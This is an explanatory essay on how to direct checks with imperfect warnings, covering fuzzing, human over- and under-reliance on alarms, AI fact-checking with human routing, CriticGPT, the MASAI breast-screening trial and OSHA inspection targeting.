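Suppose each warning takes an hour to analyze, a successful search takes half an hour, and an unsuccessful one is stopped after two hours. Directed search then takes 4.5 hours per bug found if half of the warnings are right, 28.5 hours if 10% are, and nearly 300 if 1% are. An undirected fuzzer is the better choice if it needs less time per bug. It may need only minutes on a program that nobody has fuzzed before, but it could need more than 300 hours on one that has been running on a fuzzing service for years, where the easy bugs are gone.

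Computation is cheap, though. At an assumed five cents per hour for one core, 28.5 hours cost $1.43. At the same precision, a reviewer who spends 15 minutes per warning at $60 an hour costs $150 per confirmed bug. So a fuzzer directed at warnings may do worse than undirected fuzzing and still cost far less than a person checking those warnings.

Fuzzers are useful for checking the output of language models and other monitors that raise many false alarms. The monitor flags code that may contain a bug, the fuzzer tries to trigger the bug, and developers see only the warnings that lead to a crash. *Directed Greybox Fuzzing via Large Language Model* (2025) lists several earlier systems, such as V-Fuzz, in which a neural network predicts which code is vulnerable and a fuzzer targets that code, with no person in between. Akilesh and colleagues went further by training a filter that selects which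 warnings about Rust code are worth the time to fuzz.

In such a system, false alarms no longer reduce developers' trust. That loss of trust was the main argument for reporting only strong warnings, so the monitor can now be much more sensitive. If checking a false suspicion costs 15 cents of computation and takes none of a person's time, each confirmed bug costs about $15 even when only 1% of suspicions are correct.

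But the fuzzer may fail to confirm real bugs, and the selection of test cases by Geretto and colleagues suggests how often that could happen. All 138 original combinations involved a real bug, but in 98 of them LibAFL never reached the buggy code in ten week-long runs. In most of these the harness was probably the wrong one for that bug. A correct warning tested through the wrong harness gives the same result as a false alarm.

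If 10% of warnings are right and the fuzzer triggers half of the real bugs, a warning the fuzzer fails to confirm still has a 5.3% chance of being right. The fuzzer is even less effective at finding bugs that produce wrong results without crashing, which matter a great deal to developers. In the survey by Wolff and colleagues, 39 of 44 practitioners said it was important to test whether their software functions correctly, more than named any other property.

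Writing harnesses can also bring back the cost of human labor. According to Geretto and colleagues, a harness takes a few minutes to write for a program that reads a file but can take hours for a function with complicated inputs. If each suspicion needs its own harness and each harness takes a developer an hour, confirming one bug at 10% precision costs $600 in labor, four times as much as having someone read the warnings. A language model could write the harnesses instead, but a faulty harness may crash the program on inputs it would never receive in real use, and a person then has to separate those crashes from the ones caused by real bugs.

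### An experiment with imperfect warnings

A fair test would vary the quality of the warnings while keeping the total effort equal. *Directed or Undirected*, a registered report (a study whose design is published before its full results), partly does this. It proposes ten-minute runs on versions of the Magma programs with one bug each, starting from a large stock of existing inputs. Because the benchmark gives each bug's location too precisely, the report also adds extra lines to the targets to test how sensitive directed fuzzers are to imprecision. *Investigating fuzzing strategies in a CI/CD setup* (Huang, 2024) extended these experiments from a small subset to all 50 benchmarks.

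Adding lines lowers precision in a controlled way, which the other experiments don't do. But the true location is always among the targets, so the warnings never miss the bug. And because the program has only one bug, the experiment can't measure how many other bugs an undirected fuzzer would have found.

To fill these gaps, researchers could take programs that each contain many known bugs and write lists of warnings for them in which 100%, 50%, 10% or 1% of the warnings are correct. Each list would also leave out a fixed share of the bugs. The false warnings should point to code that looks as suspicious as the buggy code, since a fuzzer might quickly abandon lines that are obviously unreachable.

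One group of fuzzers would get the warnings and another would not. Both would have the same number of processor hours, including analysis, and researchers would count the distinct bugs each group found. A third group should split its time between the two methods, because chance discoveries might make up for bugs that directed fuzzing misses. A fourth group could be directed at randomly chosen lines. If it finds fewer bugs than the undirected group, the difference is the loss from direction itself. The number of additional bugs found with real warnings, compared with random lines, measures the value of the information.

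The experiment would have nine conditions: four levels of precision, each tested with fuzzers that follow only the warnings and fuzzers that split their time, plus one undirected group for comparison. Running each condition on 20 programs, 16 times per program for 24 hours each, would take about eight years of processor time, roughly a quarter of what Kim and colleagues used. The random targets would add about another year.

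## How human reviewers act on unreliable warnings

Unlike a fuzzer, a human reviewer who has seen 99 false warnings won't test the hundredth as hard as the first. The break-even formula for directed checks treats the chance that a check detects a fault as fixed, but for a human reviewer that chance depends on the content of the warning and on how earlier warnings turned out.

Over-reliance means accepting a monitor's output, including its silence, with too little scrutiny. Under-reliance means disregarding a monitor that is right. *Navigating Imperfect Automation* (Schuler, 2024) traces the distinction to a 1997 paper by Parasuraman and Riley, who called them misuse and disuse. The cry-wolf effect is a learned form of under-reliance. After many false alarms, people respond late or not at all to the next warning, even if it is correct. Toolmakers limit false alarms to prevent this.

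Low precision can lead people to verify warnings as well as ignore them. Schuler combined earlier experiments and found that people were more likely to act on alarms without verifying them when precision was higher. When the aid performed worse, they more often looked at additional information before deciding, which is what a team wants from its reviewers. In his own experiment, participants searched images for threats while also doing a tracking task. They accepted some loss of accuracy on the images to pay more attention to the tracking, so someone who skips an alarm may have better uses for the time.

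In the code example, reviewing changes at random would be better only if the cry-wolf effect were extreme. With a lift of 10.8 and equal review times, reviewers who catch 70% of the bugs in randomly chosen changes would have to catch fewer than 6.5% of those in flagged changes.

Over-reliance can also make the random checks less reliable. *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* (Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, 2015) distinguishes automation bias, following wrong advice, from complacency, failing to notice that advice is missing. A reviewer who knows that the monitor passed a change may read it less carefully. If that lowers the share of bugs caught from 70% to 50%, then after n random reviews that find no bugs, the upper limit on the share of faulty changes rises from about 4.3/n to 6/n. Hiding the monitor's output from people reviewing the random sample avoids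 this.

### The 70% figure

In a much-cited 2007 synthesis of experiments with unreliable aids, Wickens and Dixon estimated that people tended to do worse with an aid than without one when its reliability was below about 70%. If the same threshold applied to precision, most of the monitors discussed so far would fall below it.

But reliability here means accuracy over all the aid's verdicts, including the sound items it correctly leaves unflagged. In the code example, the monitor is right about 60 faulty changes and 9,405 sound ones, so its reliability is 94.7%. The table compares it with a much noisier monitor and one that never flags anything, all at a base rate of 1%.

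| | Code example | Noisy monitor | Never warns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 60% | 60% | 0% |
| False-positive rate | 5% | 30% | 0% |
| Reliability | 94.7% | 69.9% | 99% |
| Precision | 10.8% | 2.0% | – |
| Lift | 10.8 | 2.0 | – |

The noisy monitor's reliability is just under the 70% line. About 98% of its warnings are false, yet its lift is 2. The useless monitor has the highest reliability of the three. Reliability and precision are equal if half of the items are faulty and the monitor errs equally often on faulty and sound ones, but usually far fewer than half are faulty.

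The figure is also uncertain. Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, repeated the analysis more formally for the US Federal Aviation Administration, using 12 studies. They estimated a break-even point of 65%, with a 95% confidence interval from 39% to 72%, and found no statistically reliable relationship between an aid's precision and how much people benefited from it.

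Researchers wanted to know whether a tool that predicts conflicts between aircraft was accurate enough to show to more air traffic controllers. The tool's reliability was above the whole interval if they counted a large set of aircraft pairs for which it had correctly given no warning, and below the interval if they counted none of those pairs. Leaving out the cases where the monitor in the code example correctly gave no warning would likewise cut its reliability from 94.7% to 10.1%.

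In the experiments that Wickens and Dixon included, people had access to all the raw information with or without the aid, so the results concern how an aid affects someone's judgment. A team that can read only 500 of 10,000 changes also needs help choosing which ones to read, and the 70% figure has little bearing on that choice. The figure does show that people don't automatically discard a bad aid. According to *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect*, an article on cockpit alerts, people may keep depending on an aid that is less than about 75% reliable, even when they would do better to ignore it.

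### Sending doubtful cases to people

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) studied both selection and judgment in *Human-AI Complementarity*. They took 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot had given to real users. Three trained raters judged whether each sentence was accurate, and their majority verdict served as the correct answer.

Jain and colleagues then built an AI fact-checker that splits a sentence into claims, searches the web, selects quotes, explains its reasoning and gives a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted outputs and took the most common verdict. They measured confidence in it as the share of the remaining runs that agreed.

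The AI was right about 87.7% of the sentences. The 475 people who worked without its help were right in 75.1% of their ratings, and the majority of the several ratings for each sentence was right 80.6% of the time. (An appendix gives 84.7%, apparently for the same ratings.) Based on these figures, a manager might well use the AI without human raters.

The AI did much worse on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower. It judged 60.5% of them correctly, compared with 71.3% for people. Using the human verdicts on those 280 and the AI's on the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, or about 30 more correct verdicts.

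Here the warning is low confidence, and the fault is a wrong verdict by the AI. The AI was wrong about 12.3% of all sentences and 39.5% of the 280 flagged for low confidence, a lift of 3.2. The flagged sentences included about 47% of its errors. Most warnings were false, since the AI was right about three in five flagged sentences, but following the warnings still helped.

If people had replaced the AI's verdicts on 280 randomly chosen sentences, about 20 fewer verdicts would have been correct on average, because people were less accurate than the AI overall. Accuracy would have fallen to about 86.7%. Undirected checking can be worse than no checking when a check can replace a right answer with a wrong one. In the code example, a random review usually finds nothing but does no damage.

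The 89.3% is probably a little too high as an estimate for new sentences. Jain and colleagues chose the 62% threshold because it gave nearly the best result on the same sentences, and they point out that they had no separate data for setting it. A range of other thresholds also beat the AI alone, so the choice of threshold doesn't explain the whole gain.

### What to show the reviewers

Jain and colleagues next tested whether the AI's work could help people rate the doubtful sentences. Separate groups, averaging 72 people each, received one of nine forms of assistance or none. The table gives individual accuracy on the 280 sentences for three of the groups. The "about 45%" is calculated from the other figures.

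| Shown to raters | AI verdict right | AI verdict wrong | All 280 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and selected quotes | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

Raters who saw the AI's verdicts did best when the AI was right and worst when it was wrong. When shown a wrong verdict with an explanation, they did worse than raters who had no assistance. Raters who saw only search results and quotes had to draw their own conclusions. They did somewhat better than the unassisted group even when the AI's conclusion was wrong, but that difference was not statistically significant.

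Verdicts misled people so badly partly because Jain and colleagues had selected the sentences on which the AI was least reliable. Compared with showing quotes alone, adding the AI's reasoning and verdicts raised people's accuracy by about 7 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it by about 19 when it was wrong. At those rates, adding them helps only if the AI is right more than about 74% of the time, and it was right on 60.5% of the 280 selected sentences. A test on all 1,918 sentences could easily have favored showing the verdicts, although on that full set the AI alone would have been more accurate than the people it was assisting.

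Low confidence scores didn't put raters on their guard. When the AI was wrong, raters who saw its verdict and confidence without its reasoning did significantly worse than the unassisted group, while the drop for those who saw only the verdict wasn't significant. Raters over-relied on the AI even though the interface warned them that its verdict could be incorrect, and a bonus for accuracy in another experiment didn't prevent this. Showing raters two opposing AI arguments avoided over-reliance but didn't help them even when the AI was right, possibly because they ignored the arguments, which were twice as long as any other form of help.

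Jain and colleagues then collected more ratings with search results and quotes so that they could use majority votes. The votes were right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, which raised overall accuracy from 89.3% to 91.3%. Some of this gain may come from practice, because the unassisted votes came from the first experiment and people could take part in more than one experiment.

A later round supports that suspicion. Unassisted raters from the same pool were right 82.7% of the time on the full set, up from 75.1%. Sending them doubtful sentences without assistance gave an overall accuracy of 90.3%, and adding quotes raised it only to 90.5%. On the 280 sentences, showing reasoning, verdicts and confidence lowered individual accuracy from 74.1% to 70.0%. The later votes used fewer ratings per sentence, so the totals aren't exactly comparable with the earlier ones. Still, selecting sentences for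 review continued to help, while assistance had almost no remaining benefit.

### When people do worse on the doubtful cases too

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested the same approach on 1,886 questions from nine sources, covering expert knowledge, facts, long texts and deception. The AI was GPT-5-mini, and more than 420 people recruited online answered without assistance.

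On the 952 questions in the main test, the AI answered 68.9% correctly and the human majority 49.9%. The best rule for sending questions to people reached 69.3%, which is 0.4 percentage points, or about four questions, better than the AI alone.

People had fewer chances to help, because the AI was wrong and the human majority right on only 8.9% of questions. Even perfect routing could have added no more than about 9 percentage points. Confidence was also poor at identifying those questions. On the deception tasks, its AUROC was about 0.50, no better than chance, so warnings based on it had a lift of about 1.

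People were more accurate than the AI on the sentences in the DeepMind study, by 71.3% to 60.5%, but on the 122 low-confidence questions that Xu and colleagues tested, unassisted people were right 28.4% of the time and the AI 37.7%. The warnings identified questions that the AI was likely to get wrong, but most of the people checking them did even worse. Someone who always chose correctly between the AI's answer and the human majority's would have reached 53.3%, so people knew some answers that the AI didn't, but confidence couldn't show which ones.

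When a check replaces the monitor's answer, a lift above 1 is therefore not enough, because the checker must also be more accurate than the monitor on the selected items. The participants were members of the public and the questions included graduate-level science, so experts might have been more accurate than the monitor.

Xu and colleagues also showed people the AI's two most likely answers, with explanations. Accuracy on the low-confidence questions rose from 28.4% to 38.3%. It rose by 17.4 points where the AI's first answer was right and by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points where it was wrong. They interpret this as over-reliance. The result doesn't meet the DeepMind study's stricter test for over-reliance, because people did no worse than they would have done alone. People may have copied the AI's right answers without getting better at catching its wrong ones.

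The study can't rule out a useful gain from routing. Xu and colleagues estimate that it had only a 5.4% chance of detecting an effect as small as 0.4 points, barely above the 5% chance of a positive result if there were no effect. The result does show that the success with fact-checking doesn't carry over to every task.

### Invented bugs and caught bugs

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when a code reviewer starts from a list of warnings. They trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that comments on problems in code. Trębacz, one of the researchers, later worked on a reviewer at OpenAI that posts only comments that are likely to be right.

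For most of the training code, contractors inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's answers and then described each one. The researchers therefore knew at least one real bug in each of those answers and could tell whether a critique had found it. They also tested CriticGPT on natural bugs that people had already caught in ChatGPT's code.

CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than contractors did. The contractors had a median of five years' Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each answer. McAleese and colleagues think that some people could do better than the models, and that the contractors fell behind mainly because they made fewer comments. CriticGPT also invented bugs and raised trivial complaints much more often than people did.

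A critique with more comments is more likely to include both the real bug and an imaginary one. McAleese and colleagues controlled this balance without retraining the model. For each answer, they generated 28 candidate critiques and chose the one with the highest value of

quality score + length bonus × number of comments.

The quality score came from a second model trained on contractors' ratings. A larger length bonus favored longer critiques, which were more thorough but contained more spurious claims. Varying the bonus changed the average number of comments from about two to about five. McAleese and colleagues don't know which balance would help reviewers most, because they would have to repeat the whole process of reviewing and training for each setting to find out.

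In the team experiment, contractors received CriticGPT's comments as a draft and could delete, edit or add to them. They often deleted comments and less often added their own.

| Compared with | Thoroughness of the team's critiques | Invented bugs and trivial complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Contractors alone | Much higher | More |
| CriticGPT alone | About the same | Fewer |

The contractors mainly filtered the model's warnings, removing some of the false ones without making the critiques noticeably less thorough. At the same number of spurious claims, contractors working with the model wrote more thorough critiques than the model alone did at any setting. But they didn't make the critiques more thorough than the model's drafts already were. A bug that both the model and an unaided contractor would have missed probably went unnoticed, and starting from a draft may have discouraged contractors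 from looking further.

Contractors didn't clearly like the teams' critiques more than CriticGPT's. On natural bugs, they preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 62.8% of the time and the teams' critiques to human ones 60.4% of the time, a difference within the margin of error.

Better critiques don't necessarily lead to better decisions. In another experiment, contractors saw two solutions to a hard programming problem, one of which passed all the tests, and had 20 minutes to choose the correct one without running the code. Critiques from an early version of the critic didn't help them significantly. The researchers had generated many solutions to find pairs that people struggled to tell apart, and the critic rarely spotted the bugs in the incorrect solutions.

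McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT answers, mostly not code, that one contractor had already rated flawless. When CriticGPT reported a problem, another contractor reviewed the answer with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the contractor agreed that the critique had found a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. When a second contractor rated "flawless" answers without a critique, they gave a similarly low rating only 6% of the time.

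The contractors who reviewed the flagged answers also read the critiques, so the 24% figure doesn't establish that the critic's selection had a lift of 4. The figure would be the same if flagged answers were twice as likely as average to be bad and reading a critique doubled the chance that a contractor would notice. It would also be the same if the critic had selected answers no better than chance and its critiques had persuaded contractors to mark down good ones.

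### A warning that changed nothing

People can over-rely on a monitor only if they pay attention to it. In *Does Bug Prediction Support Human Developers?*, Lewis, Lin and colleagues (2013) deployed across Google an algorithm that predicted where bugs were likely. They found "no identifiable change in developer behavior". They might have missed a small change, but the predictions clearly didn't cause a large one.

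Developers who do the same reviews in the same way as they would without predictions will find no extra bugs, even if the predictions are perfect. A correct label such as "bug-prone" may still give a reviewer no idea what to look for, whereas a CriticGPT comment points to a particular line and describes a problem with it.

The predictions may have been sound. Boyter (2015) quotes a project member who recalled that developers had judged the method behind Google's algorithm to be good at finding bad code. He thought bug prediction would be most useful in automated tools, for example to decide which tests to run first. Such tools can follow a ranking even if developers aren't convinced by it, and a manager can get a similar effect with human reviewers by putting flagged changes at the top of their review lists.

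### A trial to separate the two effects

A team can use a monitor to choose which items reviewers examine, to inform how reviewers judge those items, or both. For example, it can send reviewers flagged changes without mentioning the flags, or let them choose their own work and show them the monitor's comments on whatever they open.

The DeepMind study mostly separates the effect of selection from the effect of what raters saw. In the first experiment, raters didn't know what the AI had concluded, so the rise from 87.7% to 89.3% came from selection alone. In the second, every group rated the same sentences, so differences between groups came from what the raters saw. The 24% for CriticGPT combines both effects, as would any comparison between reviewers who read flagged changes with the warnings and reviewers who read random changes without them.

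A software team could separate them by assigning reviews at random to four groups.

| | Reviewer sees the monitor's output | Reviewer doesn't see it |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged changes | Selection and influence | Selection only |
| Changes drawn at random | Influence only | Neither |

The right-hand column is the earlier test of lift, and the difference between its two groups is the value of selection. Comparing the two groups in the top row shows how seeing a warning affects the review. Comparing the two in the bottom row shows mostly whether people read less carefully when the monitor has raised no warning. Reviewers in all four groups would record their time. Other people, who didn't know the monitor's output or the reviewers' verdicts, would establish which changes had bugs. Otherwise, a warning that led reviewers to report a bug that didn't exist would count as a success.

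Measuring how much warnings influence reviewers would take the most work. Suppose reviewers catch 70% of the bugs in flagged changes without seeing the warnings and 85% when they see them. Each group would need about 120 faulty changes to give an 80% chance of detecting that difference. At a precision of 10.8%, that means about 1,100 flagged changes per group. If the team in the code example gets 10,000 changes a week, collecting enough flagged changes for both groups would take about four weeks, and reviewing them at 15 minutes each would take about 550 hours. Planting known bugs would reduce the number of reviews needed, but reviewers who keep finding bugs may start to trust the warnings more than they would in ordinary work.

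The team could add a group of reviewers who see the flagged line but not the monitor's explanation, since raters in the DeepMind study did best with evidence and no verdict. Another group could record an opinion before seeing the warning. Jain and colleagues cite research in which this order reduced over-reliance. The team could then also measure how often a warning changes a reviewer's mind, and in which direction.

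The trial should keep the same reviewers throughout and compare their first week with their last. A cry-wolf effect takes time to develop, and practice can remove the benefit of assistance, so a single-afternoon trial could miss both.

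## Field comparisons of targeted and untargeted checking

Comparing directed with undirected checking requires assigning real cases to one or the other at random, and few organizations have done so. The closest to such a test is MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening. European programs normally have two radiologists read every mammogram, because the second sometimes catches a cancer that the first missed. In MASAI, an AI system selected which mammograms got a second reading.

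### One reading or two

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports on a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to two arms between April 2021 and December 2022. In one arm, an AI system gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the examinations that scored 10, and one radiologist read the rest. In the other arm, two radiologists read every examination without AI. The same 16 radiologists worked in both arms, rolling a die before each session to decide which arm they would read for.

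*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) adds the final results on interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between two screenings or within two years after the last one. The table's interval cancer counts are calculated from the paper's published rates of 1.55 and 1.76 per 1,000 women.

| | AI chooses one or two readings | Two readings for everyone |
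|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Recalls that found no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Radiologists in the AI arm did 44% fewer readings than those in the standard arm and found 29% more cancers, with almost the same number of false alarms. They did 181 readings for each cancer found, compared with 419 in the standard arm.

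The result for interval cancers is less decisive. Before the trial, the researchers decided to accept up to 20% more interval cancers in exchange for the saved work. The data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the AI arm stayed within that limit, but the trial doesn't establish that AI reduced interval cancers.

Counting both interval cancers and those found at screening, doctors diagnosed 420 cancers in the AI arm and 355 in the other, although random assignment should have made the two groups about equally ill. Some of the difference may be due to chance. Much of the rest is probably cancers that the next screening would have found, and a few may never have caused harm. Of the 76 extra cancers that screening found in the AI arm, 53 were invasive and 23 were in situ, meaning that they hadn't spread into surrounding tissue. None of the extra in situ cancers was of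 the lowest grade, the grade most likely to stay harmless.

### What the choice of second readings contributed

*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, is an earlier analysis of the first 80,000 women. In the AI arm, 7.2% of examinations got a score of 10, and these contained 208 of the 244 cancers found, a lift of 11.9. Only one flagged examination in 14 led to a cancer diagnosis, so about 93% of the warnings were false.

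| AI score | Examinations | Cancers found | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,875 | 208 | 11.9 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 30 | 0.8 |
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 6 | 0.03 |

These lifts are a little too favorable to the AI because they count only cancers that radiologists found. In earlier studies with the same version of the software, only 45% of interval cancers received the top score. If the same was true in the trial, the lift over all cancers was about 10.7.

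For a second reading, however, the relevant fault is a cancer that the first reader missed. Lång and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading, or about one for every 2,300 second readings. If 85% of those missed cancers have the top score, as the detected ones did, directed second readings would find about one in every 190. If only 45% do, as with interval cancers, they would find about one in every 360. The lift for second readings is therefore between about 6 and 12, and directing them would be worthwhile even if each took six times as long as an undirected one.

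But the choice of second readings can't explain why the AI arm found more cancers. Nearly all the readings in that arm would also have been done under the standard procedure, so skipping the rest could only reduce the number of cancers found. By the meta-analysis, second readings for everyone would have found about 23 additional cancers in an arm of this size, and restricting them to the top score would have missed 3 to 13 of those. Yet the AI arm found 76 more cancers than the standard arm.

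The gain must come from something else about the AI arm, or from luck. Radiologists in that arm saw the risk score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, they first read the images unaided and then switched on marks around suspicious areas. They were also told to recall women in the top 1% of risk unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. Lång and colleagues deliberately let the AI influence the radiologists, expecting them to miss fewer cancers if they knew an examination was high-risk and to recall fewer healthy women if they knew it was low-risk. Having half as much to read may have helped too.

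According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, radiologists in ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish study, read without seeing the AI's results, and examinations above a risk threshold went to a consensus meeting even if no radiologist had selected them. Hernström and colleagues report that detection rose by 4–5% in two earlier studies, including a Swedish one that used the AI in this way. That is far below MASAI's 29%, and the gap may partly reflect the AI's influence on readers in MASAI. But the studies used different software, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of the scores and marks.

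A trial like the four-group one for code reviewers could separate the effect of choosing which cases get a second reading from the effect of helping the readers. MASAI does show that a program that gives its readers this kind of help can drop over 90% of its second readings without a detectable loss.

### Readers who overruled the AI

The radiologists recalled only 39% of the women in the extra-high-risk group, despite the instruction. Among the first 80,000 women in the trial, 72% of those recalled from that group had cancer. Detection seems to have improved as the trial went on, even though so many false warnings might have led the radiologists to disregard the AI. The AI arm's lead in detection was 20% in the first analysis, and the published totals imply a lead of about 57% among the women who joined later. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists were learning to work with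 the AI and coming to trust it, but the difference between the two periods could also be due to chance.

Lång and colleagues warn that radiologists may come to over-rely on the AI once studies have found it safe, and a trial of under two years of screening can't rule that out. The setting was also favorable, since nearly all the radiologists had years of experience and the trial used one AI system and one make of mammography machine in one region. The AI arm found fewer invasive lobular cancers than the standard arm, 31 compared with 40. That may well be chance, but AI-supported screening could find many more cancers overall and still be worse at finding one type.

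The software also has to be cheap enough. The AI arm needed 0.92 fewer readings per woman. Lång and colleagues didn't measure reading time but assume that a radiologist reads about 50 examinations an hour, so the saving is about 1.1 minutes per woman. If a radiologist costs $200 an hour, the saved readings cover the cost of the AI as long as it is less than about $3.70 per examination.

### Inspecting the most dangerous workplaces

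The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) and its state partners inspect less than 1% of the millions of workplaces they oversee. From 1999 to 2014, OSHA's Site-Specific Targeting program sent inspectors to workplaces that had reported high injury rates. In *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023) used this program to estimate how many injuries OSHA could have prevented by inspecting different workplaces.

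Each year, OSHA drew up a primary list of about 3,500 workplaces with the highest injury rates and a secondary list of about 7,000 with the next highest. For every 100 full-time workers, workplaces on the primary list in 2001–2010 had reported an average of 12.8 injuries that led to time off, restricted work or a transfer. Those on the secondary list had reported 7.0, and the average for all private workplaces was 2.3. Dividing by that average gives the lists lifts of 5.6 and 3.0 in past injuries.

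Many local offices couldn't inspect every workplace on a list, so they told OSHA's software how many they could manage, and it drew that number at random. This lottery made the study possible. *Organizational and Geographic Spillover Effects of Regulatory Inspections* relies on randomized inspections because workplaces chosen for recent accidents or complaints differ from the rest in ways that also affect later injuries. A workplace with an unusually bad year will also tend to improve without any inspection. With random selection, the workplaces that weren't drawn show what would have happened to the others without an inspection.

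Researchers can use the same lottery to test rules that OSHA never followed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new rule would choose 1,000 workplaces from the lists, and that the old lottery assigned 400 of them to inspection. If those 400 later average 5.0 serious injuries a year and the other 600 average 5.5, assigning inspections under the new rule prevents about half an injury a year at each workplace. Johnson and colleagues trained their prediction models on half of the randomized workplaces and measured the effects on the other half, so that a rule couldn't appear effective just by fitting chance patterns. They repeated this with 250 different splits.

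On average, an inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a 9% reduction. Conversable Economist's *Improving Regulatory Targeting* (2024) quotes estimates for alternative rules that use the same number of inspections.

| Rule for choosing workplaces | Injuries prevented, relative to OSHA's program |
|---|---|
| Most injuries over several past years | 1.9 times |
| Most injuries predicted by machine learning | 2.1 times |
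| Largest predicted benefit from an inspection | 2.2 times |

Johnson, Levine and Toffel estimate the largest gain at up to 16,000 fewer injured workers over the decade in *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning*, published in The Regulatory Review.

OSHA could have achieved most of the improvement without machine learning, by choosing workplaces based on several years of injuries. It had looked at only one earlier year, in which a single accident could put a workplace on the list. Using several years removes much of that noise. The best model would have prevented only about 16% more injuries than this simple rule, which an agency can explain to an employer.

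The last row of the table concerns how much inspections help, which lift does not measure. A workplace may have many injuries that an inspector can do nothing about, so the most dangerous workplaces may not be the ones where inspections help most. Even so, when Johnson and colleagues trained their models on the 2001–2006 lists and applied them to the 2007–2010 lists, choosing by predicted injuries did at least as well as choosing by predicted benefit. The test also shows that the gains did not depend on hindsight, because OSHA would have had the same data at the time.

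The comparison holds the number of inspections constant, but not the hours they take. Johnson and colleagues predict the number of injuries at each workplace, which is higher at large ones, while OSHA ranked workplaces by injuries per worker. A 9% reduction prevents more injuries in a factory with 1,000 workers than in one with 50, but the larger factory probably takes longer to inspect. If inspections under a new rule took twice as long on average, most of the estimated advantage would disappear.

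The effect of inspections is also uncertain. Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, a summary by the foundation that supported the research, reports the researchers' prespecified analysis, which estimated a 4% reduction in injuries at inspected workplaces, or 0.8 fewer injuries per inspection. The estimate narrowly missed statistical significance. It covers four years and does not correct for the 24% of control workplaces that inspectors later visited. Preventing even 0.8 injuries would be worth about $43,000 at the cost per injury that Johnson and colleagues use, nearly 13 times the $3,400 that an inspection cost OSHA. Inspections at these workplaces therefore look worthwhile even on the lower estimate, but estimates of the gains from better targeting depend on finer differences within the same data.

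The lottery also drew only from workplaces that OSHA had already flagged. Its results allow comparisons between inspection and no inspection, and between ways of choosing among flagged workplaces, but they don't measure how much inspecting an average workplace would achieve. The same limit applies to ScreenTrustMRI, the trial described in *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening*. An AI selected the 6.9% of women with normal mammograms who had the highest scores, and half of the participants, chosen at random, then got an MRI scan. The trial can measure what MRI finds in high-scoring women but not in low-scoring ones, because it gave them no scans.

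### When employers supply the warnings

OSHA's warnings depend on employers' own injury reports, so an employer could avoid inspection by reporting fewer injuries. Johnson and colleagues point out that an inspection might also reduce reported injuries without making anyone safer, if employers hope to avoid another. They focused on injuries that made workers miss days of work, which are harder to leave out, and checked their results by excluding workplaces that OSHA had ever cited for bad records.

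OSHA treats a suspiciously clean record as a warning. During the study period, its lists included some workplaces that had reported very low rates or hadn't answered the survey. Claims Journal (2025) reports that the current rules still allow inspectors to select workplaces whose rates are far below their industry's average or that fail to submit their data. A software team could similarly review some changes with very low scores in parts of the program that usually produce bugs.

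### Tax audits and the size of a find

In tax enforcement, the amount each audit recovers can matter more than how often audits find something. The Conversable Economist article observes that the US Internal Revenue Service gives a lot of weight to how easily it can prove wrongdoing, and so audits many low-income people who claim a tax credit. The article contrasts this with ten audits of people who earned over $10 million, where nine find nothing and the tenth brings in $500,000.

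Those ten audits have a precision of 10% and recover an average of $50,000 per audit. Suppose ten audits of low-income claimants find errors in eight cases and recover $2,000 from each of the eight. Their precision is 80%, but they recover an average of only $1,600 per audit. The agency would collect more per dollar spent by auditing the wealthy group, unless an audit in that group cost more than about 31 times as much. Both sets of figures are made up to illustrate the choice.

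A tax agency could run the same two-sample test as a software team, counting tax recovered per hour instead of bugs per dollar. If it used a lottery, as OSHA did, to choose which flagged returns to audit, it could compare the audited and unaudited taxpayers in later years. If the audited group then declared more income than the unaudited group, the audits would be worth more than the tax they recovered directly. If audited taxpayers learned what auditors overlook and declared less, the immediate yield would overstate the benefit.

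### From mammograms and factories to AI monitors

The next table places the two measured cases beside the code example on the terms of the break-even condition.

| | Code example | Second readings in MASAI | OSHA inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| What an undirected check would find | 1 bug per 100 changes | 1 missed cancer per 2,300 examinations | Workplaces with 2.3 injuries a year per 100 workers |
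| Lift | 10.8 | 6 to 12 | 3.0 to 5.6 in past injuries |
| Cost of a check | One review | About a minute of a radiologist's time | About $3,400 |
| Share of items checked | 5% | About 7% | Under 1% |

Directed checks easily pass in MASAI unless each takes many times as long as an undirected check. The margin is narrower for OSHA, where the true lift is probably below the figures in the table because injury rates tend to fall after a bad year.

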